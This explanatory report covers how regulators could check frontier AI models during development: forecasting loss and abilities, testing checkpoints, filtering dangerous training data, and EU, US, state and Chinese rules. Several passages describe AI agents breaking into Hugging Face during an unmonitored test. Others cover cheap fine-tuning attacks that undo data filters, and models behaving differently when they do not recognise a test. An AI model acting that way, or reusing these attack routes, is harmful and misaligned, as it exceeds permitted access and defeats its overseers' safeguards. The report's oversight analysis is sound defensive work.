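During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. Its training loss measures how far off those predictions are on average. Loss falls in a regular way as the developer uses more computing power, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a common formula for it:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss and C is the computing power. The exponent b is negative and sets how quickly the loss falls, a sets the scale, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. The developer finds a, b and c by training small models and fitting a curve to the results.

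Suppose a company trains three small models with 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, and their losses are 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The first hundredfold increase in operations lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If the pattern holds, the next will lower it by 0.25, so before paying for a run of 10²⁴ operations, the company can predict that the model's loss will be 1.75.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss in this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results. Marin, a project that develops AI models in the open, registered a forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi series. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast relied on runs with 300 times less computing power and was within 0.2% of the final loss.

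Forecast accuracy depends heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts for seven of the larger Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a standard formula fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149. In the example above, an error of 0.149 would be more than half the improvement expected from the last hundredfold increase. A regulator would therefore want to see the developer's method and past errors as well as its forecast.

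Loss by itself doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, but only while the mix of training data stays the same. The K2 Team changed its mix almost halfway through pretraining, which would have made any forecast of abilities based on the earlier runs less reliable. Even with a fixed mix, a model with lower loss doesn't always score higher on a particular task.

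### Forecasting particular abilities

Forecasts work fairly well for tasks that small models can already do to some extent. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models that together took less than 0.5% of the computing power used to train a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). It predicted the larger model's scores within three points on three tests of common sense, but did worse on school science questions, where scores vary more. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed a simple curve across 130 training runs, as long as the amount of data grew in proportion to model size.

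Another approach is to learn from the training histories of other models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on public checkpoints to predict how a model's scores would change during training. Its average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary fitted curve.

Performance on harder tasks is difficult to forecast because small models score close to zero on them. If models trained with 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² operations all score 0%, there is no trend to extend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of task-specific forecasting curves extrapolate reliably. It also reports that nobody had tried the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

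In November 2026, a Stanford team got around part of this problem by giving models part of the solution before they answered (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws*). Small Delphi models score almost nothing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but models trained with as few as 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7% when shown half the words of a worked solution. Extra help raised scores in much the same way as extra computing power, so the team could fit one formula to both and use it to predict how a large model would score without help.

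Their best forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model influenced each word of the answer. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

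That is accurate enough to be useful for a training authorisation. The application for the invented model Heron allowed eight points on either side of the final estimate. A 4.3-point error would fit within that range, unlike a 21-point error, but half of the errors with hints were larger than 4.3 points.

Van Adrichem's team hopes that better forecasts will help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities, but it tested its method on mathematics and expert exam questions. The simplest kind of hint also requires a written solution, which a tester could write for a question about laboratory troubleshooting but hardly for months of work with a live virus. The team's main comparison also left out families in which every model scored zero, so it shows little about how often the method would predict an ability that never appeared.

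People have a mixed record at forecasting potentially dangerous AI abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters badly underestimated scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. Forecasters did better on the software test SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 88% and the result was 81%, and this overestimate is less serious for a regulator than the underestimate on Cybench.

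### Testing checkpoints

Tests during training can correct a bad forecast. But a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining can't reliably follow instructions, so testers have to adapt their methods, for example by giving it the beginning of a text and seeing how it continues. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote standard harmful requests as unfinished passages for this purpose.

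Testers can also measure the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose that probability rises from 10% to 30% between two checkpoints, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model gets the question wrong both times, so its score doesn't change even though it has learned something. Marin relies on such probabilities because its models' benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even when the probabilities improve smoothly.

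A third method is to copy the model, train the copy briefly to answer questions, and test the copy. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this with their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. This takes more work, but the test is closer to how people will use the finished model.

Hints can reduce the number of attempts needed for frequent testing. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that they could rank closely matched models as accurately from one attempt per problem with a hint as from five attempts without one. A ranking can show that this week's checkpoint is stronger than last week's, but not whether either has reached a dangerous level of capability.

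All of these tests can understate the finished model's abilities, which also depend on post-training and tools. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies showing that models pretrained with similar computing power can differ widely because of the abilities post-training brings out. A checkpoint's failure at a dangerous task is even weaker evidence of safety than a finished model's failure, because the checkpoint may gain the ability after a few more weeks of development.

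The developer therefore needs a margin. Heron's safeguards are adequate for a model that scores up to 65% on the biology test. Suppose the company's earlier models gained as much as 15 points from post-training and tools, and chance could shift a result by another five points. The last pretraining checkpoint should then score no more than 45%. If it scores higher, the company should strengthen its safeguards before continuing.

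The 15 points come from past models, and a new training method could add more. Anthropic gave up its fixed sixfold margin because nobody knew how large one should be. It would be safer to take a late checkpoint, give it the planned tools and a short version of the planned post-training, and measure the gain. Full post-training of the largest K2 model took only about two weeks, so a shortened trial should be practical for a developer whose pretraining lasts months.

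### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model first drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents. A simple search then flagged every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones.

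The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of WMDP's biology questions, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team had first removed questions that a model could answer by guessing from the choices, because picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time on the original test.

Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the company describes the loss of 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance as a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model already knew little about the subject. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

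Filtering seems to have more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, since their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. When they removed individual words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as one trained with about a 30th. Removing words and phrases made the model slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects. But even the models in *Deep Ignorance* are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects.

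### How long does the effect last?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on material they choose. O'Brien's team fine-tuned its filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid the main post-training safeguard.

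However, 10,000 steps cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker has a suitable collection of texts and the skill to use it. In their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. Restoring the largest model's lost performance through fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79.

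Developers can make the attack harder by training against the unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and then, once every 50 training steps, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of that text. An attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo this as to undo filtering alone. This factor grew with model size, starting from 3 in the smallest model tested. General performance hardly changed, although performance on biology fell somewhat. But undoing the protection in the largest model took only 2.1 million tokens, roughly the text of a few hundred scientific papers.

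An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. When O'Brien's team gave its filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This supports the concern about giving a filtered model a search tool, at least for information that is easy to find. One post-training method resisted this attack, but no defense the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

For an open-weight model, a filter is useful mainly against people who lack the data or skill to fine-tune. It is more useful when the developer keeps the weights private and can therefore control fine-tuning and search. A certificate for either kind of model should state which attacks the testers tried and what resources each one required.

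### Checking a filter

An inspector can read a training-data filter's settings and a random sample of the text it kept. Even if a sample of 3,000 documents contains no dangerous text, the rule of three implies that about 0.1% of the collection could still contain some, or 500,000 documents out of 500 million. Such a small share can matter because models learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

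Strict filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the material it targeted, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The paper instead proposes confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model that the developer can later delete, which works better than filtering when the labels contain mistakes. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this method could also produce two versions of a model, one for trusted users.

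A filter's score on labelled examples isn't enough to certify it. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that did best on their labelled test documents. When they added it as a second check in the real filter, the trained model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained without any filtering. They suspected that the artificial test documents differed too much from real training data. An inspector should therefore ask the developer to train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compare them.

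### Teaching safe behaviour early

Removing unpleasant text in general from training data can make a model behave worse. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of web data and fine-tuned each on mathematics problems, as an ordinary customer might. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
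|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain the danger | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags that steer the model's answers | 8.4% |

The models trained with these additions did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained on ordinary text. Every model had already had ordinary safety training, so nearly all the harmful requests failed on each of them before the mathematics training. A test at that point would have missed the difference between the models. If customers can fine-tune a model, certifiers should repeat its safety tests after harmless fine-tuning.

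This result appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams removed different material. A model can't explain a laboratory method it never learned, but it may need to have seen abuse or fraud to recognise a request for it. Rathi and Radford make a similar distinction. To refuse medical questions, their filtered models only had to tell a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one. The models trained with the most precise filter learned to refuse these questions more readily than unfiltered models did.

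The best time to start safety training depends on how the model generates its answers. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of material but introduced it at the start of pretraining, after 20%, or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the later starts produced the safest models straight after pretraining. Starting immediately worked best when the model used the warning tags to steer its answers. The earlier starts didn't reduce average benchmark scores, and training only on safe text again produced the least safe model under ordinary generation. Regulators would do better to require a result than to set when developers must start.

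Pretraining can also affect a model's alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with extra documents about AI. Documents describing well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while documents about badly behaved AI raised them. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. An inspector could check early that a developer had included documents about well-behaved AI, but would have to wait for the finished model to see whether they had reduced misalignment enough.

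### Ethical requirements

A regulator can check many ethical requirements early if they concern how the developer makes a model. Before training, an inspector can compare the training files with the developer's list of sources and licences, and store a digital fingerprint of each file so that any later swap can be detected. This would establish what data the developer used, but the records may not settle whether the developer had a legal right to use it.

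Privacy requires checks on the training data and on the model during training. Developers already commonly remove personal details from training data, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment methods. An inspector can check a sample of the cleaned data for names, addresses and phone numbers. Once training is under way, testers can try to make checkpoints repeat private text. But a model with web search can assemble a profile of someone who never appeared in its training data, so part of the risk depends on which tools the product gives the model.

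Bias is harder to assess in advance. Maini and colleagues propose a "Data Safety Report Card", which would show how much of a dataset is unsafe and how often different kinds of harmful phrases appear. A regulator could require one before training, along with a count of the languages and groups the data covers. However, their results show that cleaner data doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Testers can look for stereotypes in a checkpoint, but they need the finished hiring tool or medical product to find out whether it treats people unfairly.

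Labour conditions and energy use are the easiest to verify during development, although developers publish little about either. An inspector can read contracts and payroll records and interview data workers while they are still employed. Post-training often involves new workers, so the inspector has to return at that stage. Energy use can be estimated beforehand and then measured. If each of Heron's 50,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 120 days of training will use about 216 gigawatt-hours. Electricity meters would show whether the estimate was right, but not how much energy the model will use later, when it serves millions of users.

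Data requirements can also do harm. *Position* warns that developers' safety filters could help a government suppress information, and that filtering a public dataset affects every developer who later trains on it, perhaps without their knowledge. A regulator that orders developers to remove a subject from their training data should therefore publish the order and define the subject narrowly.

### The earliest useful check

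In this table, "firmly" means that a competent inspector with full access could settle the question at the stage shown.

| Requirement | Earliest useful check | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre can resist a stated kind of attacker | Planning | Fairly firmly, through inspection and trial attacks |
| Monitoring covers every run, and named staff can stop one | Planning | Firmly for the rules and software; partly for how staff will act |
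| The data come from the declared sources | Data collection | Firmly, if the developer kept records |
| The developer has removed personal data | Data collection | Moderately, by sampling; checkpoints can show what the model memorised |
| The developer has removed specified dangerous material | Data collection | Moderately, by sampling and by training small models for comparison |
| Data workers receive the agreed pay and conditions | Data collection, then again in post-training | Firmly, from payroll records and interviews |
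| Training stays within an energy limit | Pretraining | Firmly for training; not for later use |
| Training loss follows the forecast | Pretraining | Firmly |
| A benchmark score stays within an agreed range | Pretraining | Moderately, with a margin for forecast errors and post-training |
| The model can't significantly help someone build a weapon | Pretraining | Firmly if a checkpoint shows that it can; weakly if it fails |
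| Removed knowledge is expensive to restore | End of pretraining | Moderately, for the attacks that testers have tried |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Post-training | Moderately; testers must repeat the check after fine-tuning |
| The model behaves well when it doesn't recognise a test | Post-training | Weakly |
| The model treats groups of people fairly | Post-training for general tests; the finished product for a particular use | Weakly for the model; moderately for the product |

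## What does the law require, and at which stage of development?

No major jurisdiction requires developers to have a general-purpose AI model certified before training it. European law applies earliest in development, because a developer must tell the authorities about a very large training run within two weeks of knowing it will happen. China checks chatbots shortly before they open to the public. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but since the summer of 2026 the White House has strongly influenced when the most capable ones are released. Three bills would give the government formal power to stop them.

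### European duties, in order of development

The EU's AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* details how a developer can meet those added duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies can also show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

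The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or it becomes clear that it will. Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the threshold. At a steady pace, it would pass the threshold on the fourth day of its 120-day training run. But its developer knows the total when it books the chips, so the two weeks start during planning.

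Next, under the Code, the company must confirm a safety framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the full text to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework.

These deadlines allow training to start before the developer has confirmed its framework. Suppose Heron's maker has never built such a large model, settles its plans two weeks before training, and meets every deadline on the last day. It notifies the Commission on the day training starts, confirms its framework four weeks later, and hands it over a week after that. By then Heron has been training for 35 days and has used almost nine times the threshold amount of computing power. A company that has released a similar model before would already have a framework, so the gap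 mainly affects newcomers.

The framework must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level would need and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. This requirement is looser than the forecasts in Salvador's training authorisation, because the estimate covers the company's models in general instead of predicting a score for each checkpoint, and nobody has to approve it before training continues.

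During development, the company runs what the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. It chooses what triggers them and must justify its choices in the framework. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training compute, the end of a development stage or a decision to give more people access. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations, which is sensible for a checkpoint that can't yet follow instructions. If the results look worrying, the company has to test more widely or carry out a full assessment.

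The company can continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It must leave a safety margin for abilities that its tests missed, abilities that may appear later and ways around its safeguards. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Still, a signatory has promised to decide whether to continue while the model is unfinished, which goes further than some companies' own frameworks.

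The company must carry out a full assessment at least once before release. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid, so evidence from the training period can count. The company gives the AI Office the results in a model report, which also covers outside evaluations and the reasons for going ahead.

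That report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the Code allows the company to send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator receives the full argument for releasing it.

After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The time allowed for the first report depends on the harm:

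| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Even a company that took months to notice a breach, as Anthropic did with its January incident, would still have all five days. Samwald and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They warn that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time anyone notices, so signatories must set up ways of recording it beforehand. At OpenAI, for instance, the early signs of the July attack were spread across different teams.

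Developers of general-purpose models also have to keep technical documentation, whether or not their models pose systemic risk, although the Act exempts some free and open-source models. The Code's standard form covers the sources and selection of training data, measures against bias, and the energy and computing power used. Developers have largely stopped publishing these facts. The AI Office can ask to see the form, but companies don't have to make it public, and none of its main categories includes the pay or conditions of data workers.

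### Why the European rules are not certification

The AI Act requires something close to certification for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, but not for general-purpose models. The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment and apply the CE mark before selling it. In most cases, the maker does the assessment itself. An independent assessor is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

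A general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment of either kind. The developer notifies the Commission, writes its framework, assesses its own risks and releases the model without waiting for the Commission to respond. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's own text. A European hospital could therefore buy a certified diagnostic product built on an uncertified model.

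The difference exists because an assessor can judge a diagnostic product against its purpose, while a general-purpose model has no specific purpose. The documentation duties are meant to help firms that build on a model and have to answer for its faults. A developer that follows the Code must give these firms the information they need within 14 days of a request.

The law is weakest where companies use models internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release. The Code refers to models that signatories are "developing" or "using", and its duties apply during development, but most clearly to models that later go on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the Act didn't cover the prototype.

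### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, so the developer of Grok 4 has two years longer than the developer of a model released a few weeks later.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, more than it costs to train many frontier models.

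The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about the duties specific to them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the Office very cooperative during the year without enforcement, and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

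These requests are closer to an audit than to an approval. They can show whether a company did the work it promised during development, if the records were kept. They also give companies a reason to keep records, since a developer can't know which documents the Office will ask for later. But the Office has to discover a problem before it can act, and by then it may be impossible to recall a model whose weights have been published.

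### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It asks companies to give the government a preview of powerful new models and sets up a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days. Thirty days is longer than most outside testers have had with recent models, but the review begins when a model is almost ready for release.

Before the planned launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it then limited the first release to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had intended to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

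The administration completed a more detailed framework for evaluating models in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on August 3 without giving details of the contents, and that the White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day. The text remains unpublished. The White House later told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

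Observers disagree about whether all this amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the clearance of GPT-5.6 formalised a practice of government approval. It says OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had seen the administration make unprecedented use of export controls against Anthropic. OpenAI had also seen how Anthropic fared after trying to negotiate the terms of its contract for classified work.

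The counterargument is that the order creates no licence, and no law penalises a company for launching a model without the government's consent. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the vetting as voluntary, but gives much the same account of how decisions are made, in which the White House "ultimately calls the shots" through executive orders and export controls. The think tank calls this ad hoc governance and wants a mandatory process instead.

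In practice, the largest American developers probably do need the White House's permission to release a model, at least for their most capable ones, but the White House hasn't published the requirements for getting it. The EU, by contrast, sets requirements and collects evidence but doesn't decide whether a model may be released. A veto encourages companies to test more when they know what evidence the regulator wants. If they don't know, they may do better to spend the money on lobbying.

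The government also has few people to examine the evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, has a budget of $15 million, about 3% of the cost of a $500 million training run. Third Way considers this budget too small for systematic assessment.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three federal oversight laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later.

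All three bills would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in who examines a model and when.

| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat, after a bipartisan first version |
| Main check | Before release | Before internal use and before release | At release, with reports on internal risks |
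| Examiner | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government can block a model | By withholding approval, which every advanced model needs | By finding that a model is unacceptably dangerous | By intervening against a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR bill would create a full licensing regime. If the government did nothing, a company couldn't release its model, so the company would have to persuade the government to allow it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would write the administration's present approach into law. It would at least give companies a legal procedure to follow and a decision they could challenge. But a licensing requirement for release wouldn't cover internal use.

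*The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act (2026)*, as introduced, aimed at federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, but its main public duty comes late in that process. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which describes the July version, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when deploying it. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from models they use only internally, and very large ones would need independent verification. A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

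*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces the July bill to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. That draft would have blocked certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and its federal testing programme was voluntary. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

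SAFE AI reaches furthest into development. Government evaluators would test models before a company's own staff could use them. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

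A limit on inputs would be much easier to enforce than a limit on growth in capability. CAISI could limit the model after Heron to twice Heron's computing power and check the data centre's records. If it limited the model's gain on the biology test to 10 points, the company might not know whether it would comply until training was well under way, because forecasts of individual abilities are often wrong by more than that. But input limits, like compute thresholds, become weaker as training methods improve.

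The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This could have some of the same effect as a veto. In the earlier example, a product earns $100 million and has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If the company also had to pay for the $1 billion of harm to other people, it would expect to lose $215 million by selling the product untested, and would want to test it first. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

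The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. At Anthropic's autumn 2026 release rate, one company could release more than 20 models in that time. Some delay is hard to avoid, since CAISI would have to write standards and hire evaluators who could work inside several companies at once. But duties that need no new science, such as keeping monitoring on during every test, could start much sooner.

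Even SAFE AI might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule that requires testing before internal use may allow that kind of test. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, but only if their job included checking how the company ran its experiments.

None of this is close to becoming law. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, but a Republican president would have to sign the bill.

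### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The legislation Dario Amodei proposed in November would apply earlier in development than MONITOR or FRONTIER, because it would let the government block a frontier model's training or internal use. He also wants mandatory outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause in development.

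Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". This is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance by supporting requirements that newcomers can't afford to meet. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so some of the largest companies were asking to compete under rules they could all accept.

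The plan is a poor example of regulatory capture because it would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, and few companies would choose that to hold back small competitors. A better example is an earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Hashim feared that a weak law would replace a stronger one. A company could also benefit from regulation in this way, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks described.

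Both criticisms are more about who writes the requirements than when they take effect. Frontier developers know things about training that officials don't, so any regulator will need their help. The FAA needed Boeing's help for the same reason, and delegated too much of its work to the company.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it can apply during a training run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes rules for managing catastrophic risks from internal use and for protecting the weights of unreleased models.

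A developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer sends the same office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, but they regularly give the state some information about models that the public can't use.

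The state doesn't test models or approve their release, but it can sue a company for breaking the promises in its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, only 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training run, although a ruling that a company had lied about safety would do further damage. Several companies have already weakened their pledges to pause, and the law gives them another reason to promise less, since they can only be penalized for breaking promises they made.

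In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in other states and abroad. Most of the largest American developers are based in California, and a company that has written a framework for one state has little reason to write a different one for another.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The state also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

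CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring frontier developers to write, publish and carry out safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. The consensus is real but limited to disclosure, and each of these laws lets the developer decide what counts as too dangerous. A certifier could still build on these laws, because a published framework gives an outsider something definite to check during training.

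### China's checks before public launch

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers a service that could influence public opinion. The requirement covers most public chatbots. The company applies to its local cyberspace office, officials test the service with their own questions, and the Cyberspace Administration of China makes the final decision.

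A technical standard from February 2024 sets unusually specific thresholds for the assessment. The company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it should not answer.

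The training-data rule influences data collection even though nobody checks compliance until later, because a company that ignored the rule until the launch date might have to clean its data and train the model again. Since the rule sets its limit as a percentage, it can also allow a large number of unacceptable documents. In a collection of 500 million documents, 4% is 20 million. That may be tolerable for rude or misleading text but would be far too many for weapons instructions.

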